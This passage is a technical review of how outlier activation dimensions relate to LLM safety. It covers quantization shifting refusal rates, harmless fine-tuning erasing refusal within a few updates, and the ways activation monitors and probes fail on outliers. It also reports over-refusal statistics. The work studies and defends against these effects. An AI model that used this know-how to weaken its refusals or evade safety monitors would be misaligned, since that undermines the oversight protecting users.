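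Kadadekar also looked at the 5 per cent of neurons whose activations differ most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons, but this was true whether or not a model had lost refusals. Choosing neurons by the absolute difference in their activations favours neurons with large activations, which may have larger errors for reasons unrelated to safety.

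### Testing the rounding error itself

Kaya tested whether the rounding error itself matters or any change of the same size would have the same effect. Kaya compared three chat models with their 4-bit versions on identical prompts. The main 4-bit format rounds each weight to the nearest grid point and gives each group of 64 weights its own scale factor.

One test used 562 harmful requests and forced each reply to start with eight tokens of a compliant answer. The other used 400 jailbreak prompts and did not fix how the reply started. A judge model then classified each reply by whether it complied with the prompt.

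Kaya first ran the forced-start test with 8-bit versions, which predict text almost exactly as well as the originals. The judge's labels changed for 3 to 10 per cent of prompts, but the overall rates of compliance moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points. A changed answer to one prompt is therefore poor evidence of damage, because small errors push borderline replies both ways. The 4-bit versions changed compliance as follows, in percentage points:

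| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and −10.3 changes were statistically significant in the main tests. The first was in how often Qwen2.5-3B continued a harmful reply, which rose from 18.0 to 24.2 per cent. Human labels gave a larger increase of 19.4 points, with a wide interval of 6 to 33. The human annotator, Kaya, counted replies that had clearly begun to comply before they reached the length limit, while the judge often did not.

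After quantization, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 per cent of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0 per cent. It also refused 15.2 per cent of harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, up from 9.5 per cent, so the drop in compliance doesn't mean it became better at recognising harm.

To find out what caused the two significant shifts, Kaya made other versions of the models at 16-bit precision, adding artificial errors to the original weights. In the earlier example, the weights were W = (0.3, 0.9, −0.6, 1.2) and the rounding error was E = (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, −0.2). These are the equivalent changes:

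- The mirrored error reverses every sign, which gives (−0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0.2).
- A shuffled error keeps the same values but rearranges them, for example as (0.1, −0.2, 0.2, 0.1).
- A Gaussian error replaces the values with random noise of the same overall size.
- A scaled error multiplies them all by ½ or 2.

Kaya also tested versions made with other quantization methods. The changes in compliance, again in percentage points, were:

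| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Half the rounding error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Actual 4-bit version | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Twice the rounding error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Three shuffled errors | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three Gaussian errors | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

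A simple approximation explains why these results point to the specific error. Let g be a list of how much the model's tendency to comply changes when each weight increases slightly. If we add a times the error E to the weights, the tendency changes by about

a(g · E) + a²q

where q represents effects that don't depend on the error's sign. If g · E dominates, reversing the error reverses the shift, doubling the error roughly doubles the shift, and random errors average out to zero. If q dominates, the mirrored error pushes the model the same way as the real one, and random errors of the same size probably do so too.

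The results mostly fit the g · E explanation. The shifts were almost proportional to the error, at +4.6 points per unit for Qwen and −7.2 for Llama. Neither mirrored error had a clearly significant effect by itself, but each had a clearly different effect from the real error. The six random errors produced average shifts of +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama.

Llama's results are less clear. The effects of its real and mirrored errors average −3.3 points, so up to a third of the shift may not depend on the error's sign. Its three shuffled errors also had an average effect of −4.8 points, nearly half that of the real error. One possible reason is that Kaya shuffled errors only within small groups of weights, which preserves each group's total error. In the example, the errors add up to 0.2 both before and after shuffling. If that total affects the model's behaviour, shuffling would preserve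 part of the effect.

The experiment also does not show that rounding is generally worse for refusal than random noise. The controls covered only the two cases with significant shifts, and some random errors changed Llama's refusal by 6 or 7 points. The rounding error in a quantized model may be just one arbitrary error out of many possible ones, and it can raise or lower refusal.

This could explain why audits disagree even about the same model. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues found that 3- and 4-bit methods tend to have large errors on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82. The size of the original model's residual-stream activations also helps predict those errors. But methods with large errors on the same texts can still shift refusal in opposite directions, because the direction of the shift depends on the sign of g · E.

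Ordinary quality checks can miss such a shift in compliance. Applying half of Llama's rounding error barely changed how well the model predicted text, but reduced compliance by 5.8 points.

The AWQ results don't settle whether outliers are involved. If errors in the weights that multiply outliers caused the shifts, AWQ should have made the shifts smaller. Llama's shift vanished, but most of Qwen's remained, even though AWQ nearly halved the overall decline in Qwen's text prediction. AWQ also changes the errors in ordinary weights, so Llama's shift could have vanished for another reason.

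### Why the refusal reading did not predict behaviour

Kaya also measured each version's average reading along the original model's refusal direction, just before it replied. Quantization lowered Qwen's reading by 0.80 in the forced-start test and raised Llama's by 0.13 in the free-start test. Both changes are consistent with the shifts in compliance, since a lower reading should mean fewer refusals.

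But the reading did not always track compliance. In Qwen, one Gaussian error lowered the reading by 0.66 without making the model more compliant. With a free start, the 4-bit version's reading fell by 1.42, more than with a forced start, but its compliance did not rise. Doubling Llama's error produced the largest fall in compliance, which should have raised the reading, but the reading fell by 0.33.

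Mirroring the error raised Qwen's reading by only 0.13, whereas a change in proportion to the error would have raised it by about 0.80. Errors of this size therefore seem to lower Qwen's reading partly regardless of their sign, while the change in compliance depends more on the sign.

Quantization also changes the layers that use the reading, so the reading can fall without changing whether the model refuses. For example, if the reading falls from 4 to 3.2 but errors in later layers lower the threshold for refusal from 2 to 1.2, the margin is still 2. An average can also obscure changes in borderline requests, and a measurement at the start of a reply misses any later switch between refusing and complying. Across all versions, the correlation between the reading and compliance was −0.44 for Qwen and −0.54 for Llama, and only Llama's was statistically significant (p = 0.047).

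### Separating outlier errors from the rest

Kaya's artificial errors affect outlier and ordinary dimensions together. An experimenter could separate them by splitting the rounding error into E_out, the errors in weights that read from or write to the outlier dimensions, and E_rest, all the other errors. If the first coordinate in the example is the outlier, E_out is (0.2, 0, 0, 0) and E_rest is (0, 0.1, 0.1, −0.2).

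The experimenter would add E_out and E_rest to the original weights separately. Since the shifts grew almost in proportion to the error, the two effects should roughly add up to the full shift. If E_out changed Llama's compliance by −9 points and E_rest by −1, the errors around the outliers would account for most of the change. If the numbers were reversed, those errors would account for little of it.

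Two comparisons would make a large effect from E_out easier to interpret. One would add errors to the same number of ordinary dimensions, scaled up until they disturb the blocks' outputs as much as E_out does. This would show whether outliers matter for reasons other than magnifying errors. The other would flip the sign of E_out to check whether the shift reverses.

The experiment would need more prompts than Kaya's 400, which left an uncertainty of about 4 points either way in Llama's shift, too much to measure a small contribution. Using 1,600 prompts would halve that uncertainty. Even a clear result would not prove that the outliers carry a refusal signal, because errors around them can also change the scale of other coordinates or which tokens the model attends to. Using the rounded weights only at the first token in one run, and only at later tokens in another, would help separate the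 effects of massive activations from those of outliers at the tokens that determine the reply.

### Quantization with a safety objective

Most quantization methods are designed to reproduce the original model's outputs closely. Wee and colleagues' method, CAQ, adds a safety objective. It adjusts how a model is rescaled and rotated before rounding, to pull the quantized model's word predictions towards those of the original chat model and push them away from those of the same model before chat training. The push uses only the 500 words or word pieces whose probabilities differ most between the two.

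They rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits and measured accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety:

| Model | Unquantized | Plain rounding | Best method without a safety objective | CAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 37.5 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 35.9 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 36.5 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

The best method without a safety objective uses learned rotations and scaling to make activations easier to round. For Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 20 of the 25 points lost to plain rounding, and the safety objective added another 2.6. For Qwen2-7B, the safety objective added only 0.3. Better handling of outliers probably accounts for much of the recovery. But the recovery does not show that outliers carry safety information, because plain rounding had badly damaged the models in general, raising Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity, for example,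 from 7 to 118.

SafetyBench measures what a model knows about safety rather than whether it refuses requests. Kharinaev and colleagues gave the test to Llama-3.1-8B and to a version with its refusal directions removed, and both scored 73.9 per cent. A higher score therefore doesn't show that a quantized model has regained its ability to refuse. Wee and colleagues also report better resistance to attacks, but only for Qwen2-7B.

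Other methods repair or protect selected weights. *Q-resafe* trains the quantized model on examples built with the original model's guidance, changing only the weights it identifies as critical to safety. The paper reports that this restores safety to about the original level. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto protect weights that are critical to fairness and safety. In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le proposes projecting the quantized weights back into subspaces associated with safe behaviour.

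No one seems to have checked whether the weights these methods select are connected to outlier dimensions. If they are connected far more often than other weights of similar size, that would be a reason to run the experiment with E_out and E_rest on the same models.

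## Why fine-tuning weakens refusal

Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples can make a chat model answer most of the harmful requests it used to refuse. Researchers have attributed this to a few weights, the first words of a reply, the shape of the training loss, or the similarity of refusals to one another. None of these explanations depends on outlier dimensions. No published study seems to have tested for a link by measuring outlier dimensions and refusal in the same model before and after fine-tuning.

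### How little fine-tuning it takes

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, which made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. They also wrote ten examples with no harmful content that taught the model to put obedience first, and these worked almost as well. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, such as the everyday questions and answers in the Alpaca dataset, also weakened refusal, but less.

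In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how harmless training data affects newer models. They fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca examples, either training all the weights or using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Another model then judged how many harmful requests got a harmful answer.

| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
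|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Training all the weights on 100 examples took only 25 updates. It also lowered MMLU scores from 69 to 55 per cent in Llama and from 74 to 70 per cent in Qwen, so Qwen is the clearer case of refusal failing before other abilities. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored 28 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so by then training had damaged its abilities in general.

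LoRA delays the loss of refusal but does not prevent it. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train LLaMA-3-8B for ten epochs on about 16,700 examples of reasoning and dialogue. The success rate of attacks rose from 6 to 71 per cent.

Fine-tuning on harmless examples weakens refusal more when their gradients resemble those of harmful data, but this resemblance is not necessary. Guo and colleagues tested the suggestion that a few harmless examples are responsible because they push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones would. They trained Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. It still gave harmful answers to 53 per cent of requests, compared with 76 per cent after training on random examples.

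Refusal also declines too fast for the loss to be a chance side effect of fine-tuning. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments in which refusal dropped sharply within five updates. According to the paper, the decline would be smooth if training updates overlapped with safety-relevant directions only at random. The sharp drop may be because every harmless example rewards the model for starting to answer, so the updates all push the same way.

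### Safety in a few weights

If refusal depends on a small set of weights and fine-tuning overwrites them, freezing those weights should preserve it. Wei and colleagues had found such a set in Llama-2-7B-Chat, about 3 per cent of the weights or 2.5 per cent of the ranks. For the freezing test, Wei and colleagues ranked the weights by their importance for safety, froze a growing share from the top of the list, and fine-tuned the rest on Alpaca. The model then complied with these shares of harmful requests:

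| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two thirds of the weights, including the critical ones, helped preserve refusal when fine-tuning used ten examples but hardly helped when it used 100. Fine-tuning can therefore end refusal without changing the critical weights. Wei and colleagues suggest that it creates new pathways that bypass them.

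Fine-tuning could also weaken refusal by reducing the input to the critical weights, without changing the weights themselves. Suppose that a critical weight of 2 multiplies an activation of 3, and the model refuses when the product is above 4. If training changes an earlier layer so that the activation falls to 1.5, the product is 3 and the model answers. Refusal can therefore depend on only a few weights even if many different changes can disable it.

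### Safety in the first words

Another explanation is that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* attributes this idea to a later paper by Qi and colleagues (2025), who call for training that also affects later parts of the reply. If they are right, fine-tuning needs to change only a few word choices to weaken refusal, and supplying the right first words should restore it.

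Guo and colleagues tried this on two versions of Llama with extra safety training, after fine-tuning both on 100 Alpaca examples. When they started each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", harmful answers fell from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in the version trained on 256 safety examples, and from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the version trained on about 10,000. They conclude that the model still recognizes harm. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any competent language model is likely to continue an opening apology as a refusal.

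Guo and colleagues also restored refusal completely with ten safety examples, or with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones. The model may have recovered an intact ability, or it may have quickly learned to refuse again. Telling these apart would require checking whether the repaired model also refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. The general-knowledge and reading tests they report do not measure this.

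Training refusals deeper into the reply has not solved the problem either. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* tested this approach with three kinds of safety reply on three models, then fine-tuned each model on 10,000 harmless examples. In eight of the nine cases, the model trained on deeper refusals gave more harmful answers after this fine-tuning than the one with ordinary safety training. The paper reports that deeper training reduces the decline in safety, but this is largely because most of the models trained this way were less safe to begin with.

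### A basin in the space of weights

Peng and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a safety-trained model lies in a safety basin, a region of weight space in which small random changes leave refusal intact. Outside the basin, refusal drops suddenly rather than gradually. This fits both the loss of refusal within a few fine-tuning updates and Kaya's finding that random errors in the weights had little effect on compliance on average. But the basin alone does not explain why harmless training moves the weights toward its edge.

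If fine-tuning weakens refusal because the loss is steep, training that favours flat regions of the loss should help. Guo and colleagues tried one such method, ASAM. After 100 examples, it reduced harmful answers from 75 to 63 per cent in Llama and from 64 to 33 per cent in Qwen, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. It also preserved more general knowledge, so it may have helped by changing the models less. A fair comparison would stop both methods once they had learned the new task equally well.

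Guo and colleagues also measured steepness directly, using the Fisher matrix, which averages the products of gradients over a set of examples. Its largest eigenvalue measures how strongly the output responds to the most damaging small change in the weights. After fine-tuning, this eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold for refusals in the last layer's feed-forward output matrix, but 1.2-fold for science questions. They conclude that fine-tuning disrupts the late computation that turns recognition of harm into a refusal.

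But steepness can rise because refusal has already weakened. The gradient is large when the model assigns the target reply a low probability. If the probability of a refusal word falls from 99 to 90 per cent, the gradient of the loss with respect to that word's score grows in size from 0.01 to 0.1, and the squared gradient grows 100-fold. This could also explain why steepness fell by a factor of about 100 when the model first learned to refuse. It does not explain why steepness kept falling in the middle layers while it rose in the last, so the location of the rise may still be informative.

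The causal test is weaker evidence of where the damage occurred. The researchers copied the original model's residual stream after the final layer into the fine-tuned model, at the position where the reply begins, which restored 96.9 per cent of the original preference for refusal words. Only a normalization and the conversion into word scores follow that layer, so the copy would restore nearly all of that preference wherever the damage had occurred.

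### Refusal as an unusual training target

The "outlier" in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* is the refusal itself, not an activation dimension. Chat models answer ordinary requests in many ways but refuse in almost the same words each time. About half of Llama-3-8B's replies to harmful requests began with the same five words, while the most common opening for replies to ordinary requests appeared in about 1 per cent of them. The paper argues that a reply that varies so little is easy to learn and easy to overwrite, because it has little connection to the rest of the model's language.

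The researchers tested the first half of this claim by training models to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or an unrelated fixed sentence. Models learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps. The gradient size at the output matrix was 58.6 for the refusal and 54.4 for the unrelated sentence, compared with 7.3 for natural replies that explained the harm in each request. The larger gradients show that the model assigned low probability to the fixed replies, but they don't show that it forgets those replies faster.

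For the second half, the researchers compared models trained on fixed refusals with models trained on natural safety replies. The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after 10,000 harmless examples:

| Model | Fixed refusals, before | Fixed refusals, after | Natural replies, before | Natural replies, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
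| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Every model ended up safer with natural replies, but mostly because it started out safer. Natural replies made the increase in harmful answers much smaller only in Llama, where it was 26 points instead of 38. In Qwen, the increase was slightly larger. The paper also finds that safety replies to which the original model assigned a higher probability tend to last better, but the correlation is only 0.28 across all models and reply types. Unusual wording may contribute to the loss of safety, which still occurs with natural wording.

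### What happens to the refusal direction

Fine-tuning changes the refusal direction. Du and colleagues recalculated it while fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2-7B and compared it with the original. It drifted in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch and strongly in the deeper layers. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that the direction, when recalculated during fine-tuning, was so unstable that it often failed to control refusal.

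To find out whether the drift matters, Du and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss. It compares each token's reading along the original refusal direction with the reading before training:

penalty = sum over layers and reply tokens of |r · x_now − r · x_before|

If a token's reading was 0.5 before training and is now 0.9, it adds 0.4 to the penalty. They applied the penalty strongly at the start of training and then removed it. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, measured by the absence of typical refusal phrases:

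| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | With early penalty | With penalty and 1,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 33.5% | 17.6% |

The models learned the new reasoning task as well as before. In LLaMA-2, the safety examples alone lowered the rate only to 35.3 per cent, so the penalty lowers it further. Applying the same penalty to random directions would show whether the refusal direction itself matters or any strong constraint early in training would help.

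However, drift does not always weaken refusal. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, followed Mistral-7B through 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on chat data. The refusal direction drifted considerably, and the best layer for controlling refusal moved earlier in the network. But the attack success rate fell from 64 per cent at the first checkpoint to 58 per cent at the last. The model was already easy to attack, so this result does not show how drift would affect a safer one.

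A fine-tuned model can also stop refusing while keeping its refusal signal, because its signal for complying is stronger. Guo and colleagues converted the residual stream at each layer into word scores. After fine-tuning, the score for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. The reply depends on the difference between the two scores.

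These studies describe whole directions, and you can't tell from a cosine which coordinates have changed. Suppose the refusal direction points along (1, 1, 0) and the first coordinate is an outlier dimension. Training could move the direction to (1, 0, 1), which leaves the outlier's share unchanged, or to (0, 1, 1), which removes it. The cosine with the original direction is 0.5 in both cases.

### What happens to the outlier dimensions

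Massive activations probably survive the kind of fine-tuning that breaks refusal, since Sun and colleagues found that they mostly survive chat training, which usually takes far more than 25 updates. One exception was Mixtral-8x7B, which lost its massive activations at line breaks. No one seems to have checked whether massive activations changed in models that lost their refusals.

Outlier dimensions with high variance also persist through fine-tuning, but they can take on a new role. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight small models on five yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its variance was at least five times the average. In GPT-2, the top three outliers stayed the same and their variance grew.

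They then tried doing each task with a single threshold on the highest-variance coordinate. In GPT-2, this classified 91.7 per cent of film reviews correctly, compared with 91.8 for the full model. Its average over all five tasks was 79.7 per cent, compared with 81.9 for the full model. In BERT, the average was 69.4 per cent, compared with 83.6 for the full model. An outlier dimension can therefore encode a yes-or-no decision in some models, and refusal is partly such a decision. But these models have at most a few hundred million parameters, and training on a single label may concentrate information more than training a chat model does.

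*Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) reports another kind of outlier. When BERT-type models were fine-tuned only along a few directions in weight space that suited the task, a small number of dimensions in their components showed abnormal spikes. The spikes did not appear when the directions were random. Setting the spiking dimensions to zero lowered performance much more than zeroing random dimensions did. These experiments did not test safety either, and the lower performance could reflect general damage to the models.

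To find safety-critical weights, Wei and colleagues scored each weight by its size times its gradient, and the gradient is proportional to the activation that the weight multiplies. Weights that multiply outlier activations therefore tend to score highly on any task. They excluded weights that also scored highly on general tasks, which probably removed many of the weights that multiply outliers. Without this step, removing the top-scoring weights cut general accuracy from 58 to about 35 per cent. The 3 per cent of weights that matter mainly for safety may thus involve outlier dimensions less than other weights do. This evidence is indirect, and counting those weights by input coordinate would be a better test.

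Outliers could also amplify the changes that fine-tuning makes, as they amplify rounding errors. This effect is probably small at first with Adam-type training, which Qi and colleagues used for Llama-2. Suppose that a neuron receives 4,096 coordinates, one with a value of 60 and the others of size 1. In the first update, Adam changes every weight by about the same amount, say 0.001, with signs that all push the neuron's input the same way. The outlier adds 0.06 to the change in that input and the other coordinates add 4.1, so the outlier accounts for about 1.4 per cent. Under plain gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its activation, the outlier would account for 47 per cent.

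### Defences that act on sinks or spread the signal

The defence closest to the outlier question acts on attention sinks. The penalty that Liu and colleagues add during fine-tuning discourages attention heads from giving the sink more attention for harmful answers than for refusals. They trained models on 1,000 examples, nine tenths of them school mathematics and one tenth harmful. The table shows the share of harmful answers:

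| Model | No defence | Best rival defence | Sink penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.6% | 14.8% | 8.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.3% | 9.5% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 17.2% | 11.3% |

Llama's accuracy in mathematics was 68.5 per cent with the penalty and 64.7 without. The penalty also lowered harmful answers from 15.1 to 5.5 per cent when the training data contained no harmful examples. However, its effect is sensitive to its settings, and a somewhat stronger penalty raised Qwen's rate of harmful answers from 11.3 to 22.2 per cent.

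Training calculates the penalty by running the model on pairs of harmful answers and refusals, so the model receives a safety signal at every step. Testing a penalty on another attention statistic, calculated from the same pairs, would show how much the sink itself contributes. Even if the sink is essential, the outliers need not change, because training can change the queries without changing the massive activation.

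Other defences are meant to spread the safety signal over more of the model. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained three models to give longer refusals that contain a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a reason. With the refusal direction erased, these models still refused 91 to 97 per cent of harmful requests, while ordinary versions refused 14 to 21 per cent.

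The researchers believe that longer refusals spread the signal over more dimensions, but they did not measure coordinates. Another possible explanation for the result is that opening a reply with a neutral overview can delay the refusal by several sentences, so a direction measured at the end of the prompt may miss part of the decision. They tested only the removal of a direction, so it is unknown whether longer refusals survive harmless fine-tuning better.

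Spreading variation across more directions has also reduced over-refusal. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on different mixtures of general and safety data. As the share of safety data grew from 0 to 40 per cent, refusals of harmless requests rose from 63 to 84 per cent, and variation in the residual stream became concentrated along a few directions. Penalising this concentration reduced these refusals by more than 35 percentage points. The directions could be outlier dimensions or mixtures of many coordinates, and checking their largest entries would show which.

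### How to test the link

The simplest test would be to repeat the 100-example experiment on OLMo-3-7B, which has almost no outlier dimensions. If that model loses its refusals as easily as Llama and Qwen do, then fine-tuning can weaken refusal without dominant outliers.

In models with outliers, an experimenter could work out how much each coordinate contributes to the change in the refusal reading. For the original refusal direction r, the average change at the decision position is

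change in reading = r₁Δx₁ + r₂Δx₂ + … + r_dΔx_d

where Δx_i is the change in the average value of coordinate i on the same harmful requests. If the reading falls by 3 and the outlier dimensions account for 0.1 of that, they contribute little directly. If they account for 2, the experimenter could copy only those coordinates from the original model into the fine-tuned one at a middle layer. Copying ordinary coordinates with the same share of the refusal direction's squared length would provide a control.

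This would miss indirect effects through normalization and attention, so the experimenter should also split the weight changes into those around the outlier dimensions and the rest, and test each set separately with the controls proposed for rounding errors. If the model still refuses with only the changes around the outliers, but does not refuse with only the other changes, the changes around the outliers are neither sufficient nor necessary for the loss of refusal.

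## What outlier dimensions do to activation monitors

An outlier dimension can ruin a monitor that compares raw activations by distance or angle. It does much less harm to a linear probe trained on standardized activations. Such probes usually still work on a quantized copy of a model but often fail on a fine-tuned one. In both cases, the alarm threshold needs rechecking.

### How a monitor reads activations

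A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and flags the text if the sum reaches a threshold T:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. A projection monitor uses the same sum, but takes its weights from a direction such as the difference of means. A distance or cosine monitor compares the activation with stored examples of harmful text. Developers often set the threshold T so that the monitor flags a fixed share of harmless prompts, such as 1 per cent.

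Suppose a monitor reads two coordinates. The first is an outlier that varies with a standard deviation of 100, whether or not the prompt is harmful. The second has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 4 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. The stored harmful example is (100, 4), and two new prompts arrive:

| New prompt | Activation | Distance to example | Cosine | Distance after standardization | Cosine after standardization |
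|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (−50, 4.5) | 150 | −0.99 | 1.6 | 0.94 |
| Harmless | (110, 0) | 10.8 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 0.24 |

On the raw activations, both measures match the harmless prompt to the harmful example, because they depend almost entirely on the outlier. Dividing the outlier coordinate by 100 and leaving the other unchanged reverses the result. A linear probe with weights (0, 1) and a threshold of 2 ignores the outlier and classifies about 98 per cent of prompts correctly.

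A projection monitor can fail as badly as a distance monitor. With 50 prompts of each kind, chance alone would typically make the outlier's average differ by about 20 between the two kinds. The difference of means would then be about (20, 4), with 96 per cent of its squared length in the outlier, and the monitor would do no better than guessing.

### Standardization and regularization

Standardizing a linear probe's inputs matters in practice because it affects which weights training produces. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) points out that it cannot change whether a linear classifier can separate two classes, since the weights can compensate for any rescaling.

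One reason is the step size. At the start of training in the example, the loss curves more than 1,000 times as sharply along the outlier's weight as along the useful weight. Plain gradient descent must take steps small enough for the outlier, so the useful weight changes slowly. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) describes probes trained to predict the next word from each layer. In layers with massive activations, these probes did worse than guessing evenly among all words. Standardization closed most of the gap with probes on a model without such large activations, and leaving out the first token closed the rest. The information was present in the activations, but the probes had not learned to use it in the training time allowed. Adam-type training reduces this problem by rescaling each weight's steps, and Kramár and colleagues use a version of it for their Gemini probes.

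Regularization can also favour outliers. It usually adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, to stop the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training data. To separate the averages by 4 points, the probe could put a weight of 1 on the useful coordinate, for a penalty of 1, or a weight of 0.2 on the outlier's chance difference of 20, for a smaller penalty of 0.04. After standardization, the chance difference is only 0.2, so using it would take a weight of 20, for a penalty of 400.

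The best penalties are often strong. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, chose the penalty by testing probes on held-out prompts. For every model, the best setting was about 300 to 1,000 times as strong as their software's default. They standardized the activations first, so the penalty did not favour large coordinates.

The sample of tokens used for standardization matters too. If one token in 100 has a value of 2,500 in some coordinate and the others vary by about 1, the standard deviation is about 249. Dividing by it shrinks the ordinary variation to about 0.004, and the penalty then discourages the probe from using that coordinate. Reblitz-Richardson recommends computing standard deviations at the positions and in the chat format that the monitor will read, excluding attention sinks.

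### Which tokens the monitor reads

A massive activation at the first token can turn an average over tokens into a measure of prompt length. A value of 2,557, typical of LLaMA2-7B, adds 256 to the average of a 10-token prompt but only 26 to that of a 100-token prompt. If the harmful training examples are shorter, a probe could learn to detect short prompts instead of harmful ones. Excluding the first token prevents this, though some models also have massive activations at later tokens. Reading only the last token before the reply also avoids most outliers, since they do not dominate there in the models measured so far.

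However, a monitor for long conversations usually has to read many tokens, and its method of combining them can matter more than any outlier. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens, as well as on harmless conversations about security:

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
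|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe, highest average over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |

The first probe fails because a short harmful request hardly changes an average over so many tokens. The second detects the request but also reacts to brief peaks in harmless text. The third learns which tokens to weight and averages them within short windows, which mostly avoids both problems.

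Anthropic's production probe also averages scores to avoid false alarms from single tokens. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) average the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training and use a moving average when it runs. Neither company attributes the peaks to outlier dimensions. Averaging would also reduce a peak caused by an outlier dimension, but a peak hundreds of times the usual size would still stand out after averaging over 16 tokens.

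### Layers and numerical precision

Anthropic's probe reads every layer. The version for Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4 per cent of the harmful exchanges in a set of about 7,000 attempts to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and versions that read fewer layers missed more. An outlier dimension often persists through most layers, so an all-layer probe may receive it dozens of times. Standardizing each coordinate separately in each layer keeps these copies from dominating.

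In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) built a working monitor based on the angles between activations. They joined each token's activations across all layers, measured the angles between these and the activations of 600 stored examples, then trained a probe on the 600 angles. Joining the layers could be riskier for this kind of monitor, because the layers with the largest values contribute most to the angles. Bakker and Louizos tested it on six models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have strong outlier dimensions.

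AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The angle monitor reached 0.949 for unsafe replies to one set of prompts and 0.875 for another, compared with 0.965 and 0.886 for ordinary probes. It read the tokens of the reply, so it avoided the first token of the prompt. A trained probe can also combine many angles to detect small differences that any single angle would hide. Outlier dimensions are therefore mainly a danger to monitors that put a threshold directly on one raw distance or cosine.

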